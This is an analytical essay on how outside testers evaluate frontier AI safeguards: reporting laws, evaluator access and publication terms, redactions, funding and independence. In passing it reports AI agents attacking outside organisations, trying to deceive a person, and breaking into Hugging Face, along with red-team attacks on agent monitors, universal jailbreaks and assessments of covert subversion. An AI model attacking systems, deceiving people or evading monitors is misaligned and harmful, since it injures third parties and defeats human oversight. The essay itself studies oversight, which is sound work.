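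The task force has also told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It probably didn't mean a private company's red-team findings, since the demand followed a run of cases in which models had attacked real systems.

### State laws and reportable incidents

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes a patchwork of state laws, three of which apply to the largest developers of frontier models.

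California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose, when they release a model, the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

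A safeguard weakness that testers find would almost certainly not count as an incident under California's law. The law covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by tampering with model weights, theft of weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to elicit that behaviour. If a red team found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, the company would not have to report it under this provision. The attacks that agents made on outside organisations during UK AISI's tests in July probably wouldn't count either, since nobody was hurt and the person the agents tried to deceive did not work for the developer.

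New York's legislature first passed a broader definition of a reportable incident, which included a critical failure of technical controls if it gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A severe jailbreak might have met that test. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's closely, so a jailbreak finding probably doesn't have to be reported in New York either, and the state's faster reporting deadline makes little difference.

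Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits give an outsider a regular reason to ask about safeguards, but the result depends on the standard the auditor applies. If that standard is the company's own framework, a company that promises little can pass easily.

There is a case for a high reporting threshold, because companies find weaknesses constantly and an emergency office that received a report on each one would soon stop reading them. A rule could cover only universal jailbreaks of models that have crossed a danger threshold, and only if they remain unfixed after a set number of days. The office would then receive few reports, and most would be useful.

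### The European Union's evaluator rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. The European Commission may demand access to such a model, even a closed one, and evaluate it itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

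The Act does not require companies to use outside testers. That commitment comes from the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They also agree to offer outside evaluators free access after release, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

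Two exemptions limit the requirement to use outside evaluators. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The first exemption could matter a great deal for safeguards, because companies release new versions every few months, and a minor update with a redesigned classifier may look no riskier than the version before it. The company makes that comparison first, but it has to justify its decision to the Commission's AI Office.

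The Code gives findings a regular route to a government, although it does not define the "appropriate" access that evaluators should get. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, which includes outside evaluators' reports as far as confidentiality terms allow, or explains why they used no outside evaluators. A jailbreak found before launch can reach officials this way even though it is not a "serious incident" under the Act, a term that covers only actual harm. But a strict non-disclosure agreement could keep the evaluator's full report from the AI Office.

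Even in Europe, access has come by agreement. The Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic would give it access to Mythos, two months before it could fine a company for refusing. Anthropic knew that power was coming, so the case is not clear evidence for either voluntary or mandatory access.

### Britain's institute without legal powers

UK AISI is not a regulator and can't require a company to provide a model, delay a launch or fix a flaw. A company that refuses to work with it breaks no law. The Labour party came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the institute still tests models only when companies agree.

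A government institute that tests models by invitation can still influence companies through its expertise, its advice to ministers and its publications. Its trend reports help governments plan, but they often don't name the companies, so a hospital choosing between two models can't use them to tell which is safer. Naming companies would put more pressure on the weaker ones, but it would also give them a reason to stop inviting the institute.

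### What a finding changes

In public cases, findings most often lead to a fix. CAISI's report on ChatGPT Agent led to one within a business day, and UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 led OpenAI to mitigate specific jailbreaks before launch. Delays are rarer. OpenAI itself decided to hold back parts of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards.

Advice to ministers is harder to trace. A briefing may change a defence plan or a negotiating position without anyone outside government hearing of it, so outsiders can't check whether officials acted on a finding, and the lack of a visible response doesn't prove that they ignored it.

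Government responses have not matched the severity of the findings very well. The most drastic intervention so far followed a bypass that, on Anthropic's evidence, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from older models. Rozenshtein reported at the time that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking, a much more serious kind of finding, in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, but could only tell OpenAI and wait for repairs.

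### Mandates and voluntary cooperation

The best argument for voluntary testing is the access it has already produced. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic opened their unreleased safeguards to government teams without being legally required to. A statute could require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it could not easily make engineers explain where they think the weak points are. Companies facing penalties might also have lawyers review every answer and write less down.

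Voluntary testing reaches only the companies that want it. In FAR.AI's July ranking, the two companies with the longest record of government red-teaming did best. That may be because careful companies are more willing to invite testers, in which case voluntary testing would miss the companies whose safeguards most need attention. Agreements can also lapse when they become inconvenient, as UK AISI found when Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1.

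Another objection to the voluntary system emerged in June, that it was less voluntary than it looked. A company that cooperates because it fears an unexplained order has the burdens of regulation without its protections, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should be able to block a model that third-party assessment shows to be unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the process. The Cato Institute, which worries more about government overreach, also wants the executive's powers defined, though presumably much more narrowly.

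A law could require only a minimum and leave deeper collaboration with company engineers voluntary. It might require companies to give a government evaluator at least 20 business days with the launch version, safeguards attached, and a stripped-down version for comparison, and to report unrepaired universal jailbreaks. The main drawbacks would be slower launches and a larger testing staff than CAISI's $10 million budget could support. Without more funding, companies might wait weeks for tests that the evaluator lacked the staff to run.

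Congress is unlikely to pass such a law over the president's objection soon. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. 80,000 Hours thinks mandatory incident reporting might attract that many. But if Congress borrowed California's definition of an incident, a jailbreak found by a red team would still go unreported.

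## Who chooses, pays and edits the testers

Until a law sets the terms, how far the public can rely on an outside test will depend on the contracts between companies and testers. A tester can be independent in some respects and not in others. For example, a nonprofit that takes no money from a company may still need its permission to publish, while a consultancy on a large fee may be free to publish what it finds.

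Testers' independence is easier to check when split into separate questions: who selected them, who paid them, who decided what they would examine, who had the last word on the published report, and what other personal or business ties they have to the company. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed enough about their new programmes to answer many of these questions.

The programmes followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI later said assessors should have "editorial independence".

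### The terms of late 2026

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and three tiers of access for outside evaluators on 15 October, NDTV reported. First-tier evaluators run narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, the only organisation in the third tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Newer partners start in a lower tier while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic.

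OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR and Apollo Research had tested its models before. Transluce is a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. OpenAI negotiated a separate scope with each organisation instead of setting up tiers.

| Tester and company | Task | Access | Publication |
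|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited to the review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Red-teaming, alignment evaluation and safeguard tests | Details unsettled in October | Narrower rights than METR's, details unsettled in October |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
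| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff contacts | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo may explain; limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, not yet agreed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
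| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Few of these engagements concern the safeguards that stop customers from getting help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. At Anthropic, the evaluators whose work is closest to misuse are SecureBio, which needs approval to publish, and Faculty, whose rights were still under discussion. METR has the strongest rights, but its published work on Anthropic has mostly dealt with misbehaving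 agents and AI that speeds up AI research. The new terms therefore help readers judge whether Claude's biological safeguards work less than the announcements might suggest.

### Who picks the testers

Both companies choose their own evaluators, so either could pick lenient ones. The choice of METR is some evidence that they have not. In a May review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, METR objected to how Anthropic had interpreted a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic put METR in its highest tier. This is only one case, and METR is prominent enough that a company might be harmed by avoiding it. A less well-known tester who made the same criticisms might not be invited back.

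In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest that the article discloses. Approval can be a routine security check, since team members will see unreleased models. Using it to exclude a particular critic would be more worrying, and outsiders would struggle to find out unless the assessor could say that OpenAI had turned someone down.

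OpenAI also approves which of its employees some assessors may talk to. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She said that staff tell outside researchers what they are missing.

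Limits on whom testers can question also matter in tests of safeguards. A classifier's documentation may describe how it should work, while the engineer on call knows that it lets messages through when traffic is heavy. Testers who can question only approved people may never speak to that engineer.

Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic. But it usually withholds the model's architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

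#### The charge that OpenAI fell short

Critics concluded that the November terms fell short of Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but found the access "nothing like employee level". He also pointed out that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, whereas METR can report on this at Anthropic.

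OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims. What OpenAI may provide includes source code, training data, model checkpoints and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

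The critics are right that these terms don't match the promise of employee-like access. Employees don't need permission to talk to colleagues, and they would struggle to do their jobs if they couldn't read internal messages. OpenAI's reply gives reason to expect better terms later, but it doesn't show that the current ones are employee-like. The access may still be enough for the questions OpenAI has asked the assessors to answer, since a team examining one training run needs that run's records much more than it needs Slack.

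### Who decides what to examine

METR had wanted a broader assignment at OpenAI. In October it published a proposal for alignment assessments that would survey misbehaviour widely and look for the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive". OpenAI chose the subject, its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments.

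Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developers and that monitors could detect reasoning behind subversion. When a claim is stated in advance, the tester knows what would count against it, and the company can't easily reinterpret the result afterwards. But a list of claims does not cover dangers that nobody thought to include. UK AISI faced a similar limit when it tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with requests that OpenAI had supplied.

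Testers who depend on the company for records may not know that something is missing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI did supply the records when asked, but a less careful team might have written its report after two days without noticing the gaps.

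Time and staff also limit the choice of method. The investigators had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. OpenAI did not impose this method, but a team of three with six days on site had few alternatives.

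### Who edits the report

#### The dispute of October 2026

About a month after Amodei's promise, a Reuters story in The Indian Express reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced METR's terms, which include no veto.

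Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

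The replies resolve only part of the dispute. Anthropic confirmed that it wants the right to approve newcomers, who have the least reputation to protect them in a disagreement. OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with its 2025 contract excerpts, which required written approval for any publication, although the company may have changed its terms since. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

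More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators that lists independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. The White House Accord, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, calls for outside evaluation but does not settle who may edit the results.

#### Redactions that readers can and cannot see

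A company that cannot veto a report may still be able to remove the evidence from it. Readers are worst off when the company can redact a report and the testers cannot say so. METR and Redwood accepted such terms for a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, in which they attacked the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Each organisation sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and worked on devices that never left OpenAI's premises.

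OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators, the nonprofits METR and Redwood, could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of the repairs and cannot tell what the summary leaves out. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

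METR's earlier pilot at Anthropic, in March, was also partly private. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and wrote a 26-page report. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic received the full report, while only some METR staff received a redacted version. This protected Anthropic's secrets but prevented most of the employee's colleagues from checking the work.

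METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This simple disclosure reveals no secrets and lets readers judge the rest of the report much better.

In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview company researchers. METR concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence. METR disclosed that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

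Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks. He also said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. This project began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it doesn't show how METR's new terms work in practice.

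An argument like McCandlish's applies to safeguard testing, where publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous. Companies have a good reason to redact the attack, but a much weaker one to redact how many hours it took, how many attempts failed, or which version the testers attacked. An agreement that lists the categories a company may redact, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does, makes it harder to use the danger of publishing the attack as an excuse for hiding these other details.

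#### What a veto does to a clean report

A power to block publication does most harm when the public doesn't know how many tests took place. Suppose a company's safeguards are as likely to be weak as strong, and a good tester finds the flaw in weak safeguards 80% of the time and never reports a flaw in strong ones. If readers know that the company hired one tester, and that tester publishes a clean report, the chance that the safeguards are weak falls from 50% to about 17%. That figure would be the same if the company could veto publication, because a veto would only replace a bad report with silence. Readers who knew about the test could then suspect that it had found a flaw.

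A company could quietly hire four testers, who work independently, and release one clean report. If the safeguards are weak, the chance that at least one tester misses the flaw is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%, so the clean report lowers the chance of weakness only to 37%. Anthropic's control over SecureBio's current review is less serious because the company has announced that the review is under way, and people will notice if it never appears. Companies could reduce the problem further by publishing a list of every outside test they commission.

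#### Using what employees say

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

A rule like this is sensible because an employee can be mistaken about a system that someone else built. But it also lets OpenAI withhold accurate but embarrassing statements. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for two weeks and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo would have to find the logs or report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. The right to report a refusal is valuable because it gives OpenAI a reason to respond.

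Apollo also accepts that OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's terms are stricter, since it cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests of its own models, so the public may learn whether the tests are generally good without learning what they missed in the most advanced systems.

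#### Influence that no contract mentions

METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said OpenAI had also redacted nonpublic information, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

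This pressure would exist even if OpenAI had never asked for a change. Rumman Chowdhury, a former U.S. science envoy for AI who now runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. Even when a publication clause prevents a company from deleting a sentence, a tester can soften it in the hope of being invited back. Few testers have been as frank as METR and Redwood, whose admission helps readers allow for this.

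### The dismissals at OpenAI

Company employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. Around the start of October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, via KJZZ, 2026) reports that two of them linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details or anything in writing, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

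Wang gave a different account of her own case, saying OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. All three disputed OpenAI's reasons, and Balesni called them a pretext.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. It said the three had more than once violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which include continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

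*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Both sides' accounts therefore include contact with evaluators, and the disagreement is over whether the researchers broke legitimate rules. Neither side has published documents that would settle it.

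The effect on future testers may be much the same either way. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest response is to say less. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules on what staff may tell an assessor, without discussing the individual cases. Apollo's approved list does some of this, since the people on it at least know they have permission.

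### Who pays

The payment OpenAI offers its assessors does not depend on what they find, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results. Testers who hope to be hired again still have a reason to avoid annoying the client.

METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, METR is funded by donations and discloses that companies give it free access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In August, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months.

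The free tokens can be worth a lot. A thief who stole one of METR's keys in March spent about $600,000 of donated credit in three weeks, or roughly $10 million a year. METR's own use may be much lower, and with $71 million in commitments it could probably pay for its tokens. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model, so refusing cash removes much less of the companies' influence than it might seem to.

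AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Taking credits from six companies makes it less dependent on any one of them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, as saying that the institute took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind. For auditing on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested that the industry pay into a common pool, which would separate the fee from the choice of auditor.

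Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, with no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Yet it pays Accenture, the consultancy that bought Faculty this year, directly for the first phase of their work. Anthropic says that governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations. Neither yet provides enough money, so for now the choice is often between a tester the company pays and a charity that can afford to work for free, and few groups can raise money as METR has.

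### Personal and business ties

Accenture and Anthropic each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the evaluation work, Clubic reports, so they are business partners as well as tester and client. Marc Warner, chief executive of Accenture's subsidiary Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". His staff may well be rigorous, but a harsh report on Claude's safeguards could cost Accenture much more than one testing contract. US law has restricted a similar conflict in accounting since 2002, when Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

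Goodfire's case is less clear. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Refusing that much money suggests that the founders value their independence. But Goodfire's work for OpenAI is largely helping OpenAI's researchers debug models, which makes Goodfire closer to a supplier than an auditor. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

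Anthropic has also started talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers depend on, so Hugging Face would be testing a customer of its parent company. Hugging Face would also bring first-hand experience of agents attacking a real company.

A tester's ties to a movement are harder to assess than its contracts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other critics say METR is not really independent of Anthropic because both come out of the AI safety community. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's two chief executives, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

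The grants are old and small compared with METR's current budget, and METR has since published criticism of Anthropic. Shared beliefs could still affect which risks METR looks for. People who worry most about losing control of AI may examine that danger more closely than, for example, how often a classifier blocks chemists with legitimate requests. This would be a reason to add testers with other interests rather than to distrust METR's measurements.

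METR tries to avoid forming new ties to AI companies. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or made at their direction. Its staff embedded at Anthropic work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded staff's work.

UK AISI, a government body, helps fund FAR.AI and has collaborated with it on red-teaming. The funding gives FAR.AI income that doesn't come from the companies it ranks. But when the two reach similar conclusions about a company's safeguards, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected, because one funds the other and they may share methods. FAR.AI also tests models for companies, including OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in FAR.AI's July ranking. That ranking used automated attacks and published pass marks, which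 left FAR.AI little room to favour a client. It would have even less if outsiders could rerun the attacks.

The AEF-1 standard already includes questions for evaluators about conflicts of interest. The most useful answers would state who funded the work, the approximate value of any free access, and any other business between the tester's owner and the company, since readers can't judge how much a tie matters if the report calls it only "a partnership".

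## Weighing independence against close collaboration

Many of the ties that make a tester less independent also help it find flaws. METR could not have estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research without the data that Anthropic later cut from the report, and UK AISI could not have attacked OpenAI's unreleased safeguards without help from OpenAI's engineers. A tester that works without such access and help can publish whatever it likes, but it may find much less.

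### The case for working closely

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for close collaboration because some of the information behind the company's safety decisions would help criminals or competitors if published. Anthropic instead shows this information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as its own staff do.

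The best-supported benefit of close collaboration for safeguard testing is that testers know the system better. UK AISI found the configuration flaws in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 partly because it had design documents and could attack the whole product. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the institute's first year, lists among the things evaluators need regular technical discussions with company teams, a helpful-only model and the ability to switch safeguards off, none of which an outsider with a customer account has.

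Speed of repair is a weaker argument for close collaboration. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, but a more independent tester can also report quickly, as FAR.AI did before publishing its ranking. Close collaboration matters more after the repair, because a team that still has access can attack the new version the following week.

The claim that long engagements find subtler flaws comes mainly from Anthropic, which gave no counts. UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 is consistent with the claim, but the safeguards may simply have remained fairly easy to break. A company could test this by giving a team that had worked on its safeguards for months and an equally skilled new team the same number of hours to break them. No company has published such a comparison.

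### The case for keeping a distance

Testers who work at a distance from the company can publish their evidence along with their verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies don't make structured claims about that risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Her argument has less force for safeguards, because an attack either extracts the forbidden answer or doesn't, and a second expert can repeat it. But to judge how serious the result is, readers still need to know the hours the testers spent, their failed attempts and the access they had.

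Independence from the developer removes its influence on the tester, but the tester may still have a stake in the result. Cisco and F5 test models and also sell security products, so alarming results may be good for business, and a nonprofit may depend on donors who already think AI is dangerous. The best protection against these interests is a method that outsiders can rerun.

The strongest argument for independence is that it makes it easier to compare companies publicly. FAR.AI could run the same attacks on four companies' models and rank them because it needed no company's permission. METR had much deeper access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, but says it tried not to invite salient comparisons of their capabilities or safety. A tester that works closely with companies may therefore publish less about how they compare, even though it knows more. The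 ban on working at two companies at once, which The Indian Express reported was under discussion, would rule out even a private comparison.

Account enforcement is easier to test without close collaboration because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, special treatment of the testers would undermine the test. The testers would probably need a legally binding promise from the company not to sue them for breaking its terms of service.

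### Three ways closeness can mislead

#### Testers who judge their own advice

A team that tests a fix it helped design is partly evaluating its own work. Even an honest team may not look for flaws in the part it thinks it fixed. AISI's account of its first year gives evaluators both roles, as an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" in improving their systems. Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a clear example of this overlap. The National Nuclear Security Administration both wrote the classifier's list of warning signs and checked its scores, so a sign missing from the list would probably have been missing from the test as well.

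The best reply to concerns about independence is that a red team tests its own advice severely when it attacks the repaired system. Consultants who review their own plan can talk themselves into approving it, but a red team that breaks a repaired safeguard has to report that it broke. UK AISI reported new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs that its own findings had contributed to. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, have long cooperated with their clients while attacking their systems.

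This reply is much more convincing when the team breaks the new version, because its earlier advice then doesn't matter. If the team can't break it, readers have to wonder whether the repair is good or the team is looking in the same places as before.

Close collaboration can weaken independence more in reviews of written safety arguments than in safeguard testing, because a bad argument doesn't visibly fail the way a safeguard does. Anthropic revised its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models while METR was reviewing it, so METR judged a document that its own comments had helped shape. For a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR published separate reviews of the text it first received and the updated text, and recommended that readers use the first review. Safeguard testers could similarly publish the results of their first and last attacks side by side.

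#### Defences tuned to one team

If a company keeps fixing whatever one red team finds, its product will eventually resist that team. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard stack has 40 weaknesses and the team's methods can reach 25 of them. After enough rounds of testing and repair, the team will find nothing, but 15 weaknesses will remain, and a team with different methods might find one of them on its first day.

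This could affect the trend in how many expert hours UK AISI needs to break safeguards. If a company has spent a year learning how the institute attacks, the institute will need longer to break in, even if an unfamiliar attacker would not. AISI already had a related concern in its first year. It wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and a way to tell them enough to fix problems "without revealing our full testing methodology". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies promise not to keep test material or train on it without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant distinctive "canary" text in their tests and check later whether a model has learned it.

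These protections work better for a fixed set of questions than for jailbreaks, because engineers can't fix a flaw they haven't seen. A red team could hold back a few working attacks and use them only in the final round. That does little harm with a prototype, but with a released product it would leave customers exposed for the sake of a cleaner measurement.

The 25 repairs in the example are still real, and many attackers would have used the same methods as the team, especially if those methods were public. Skilled testers also change their methods, and UK AISI now has an automated technique for generating new jailbreaks. So tuning probably exaggerates how strong a defence is, but the gains still have some value. The size of the exaggeration depends on how much attackers differ from testers, which nobody has measured.

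#### Testers who need to be invited back

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that testers may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access to future models. It compares this with the accounting failures at Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, whose auditors earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. In some fields, auditors treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a possible threat to their independence. If access were counted the same way as fees, a tester that works with four AI companies would exceed either threshold with every one of them.

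The best evidence that close collaboration can limit an evaluator's independence comes from METR's unusually frank account of its Frontier Risk Report. METR says its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It let companies leave silently at any point before they had approved the use of their information. It set itself a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

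METR replies that it stands by its conclusions, and its public criticism of Anthropic's February risk report makes that easier to believe. The companies also had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report itself, though earlier agreements had sometimes given them that right. A careful editor might well cut a weak, irrelevant claim, whoever it was about.

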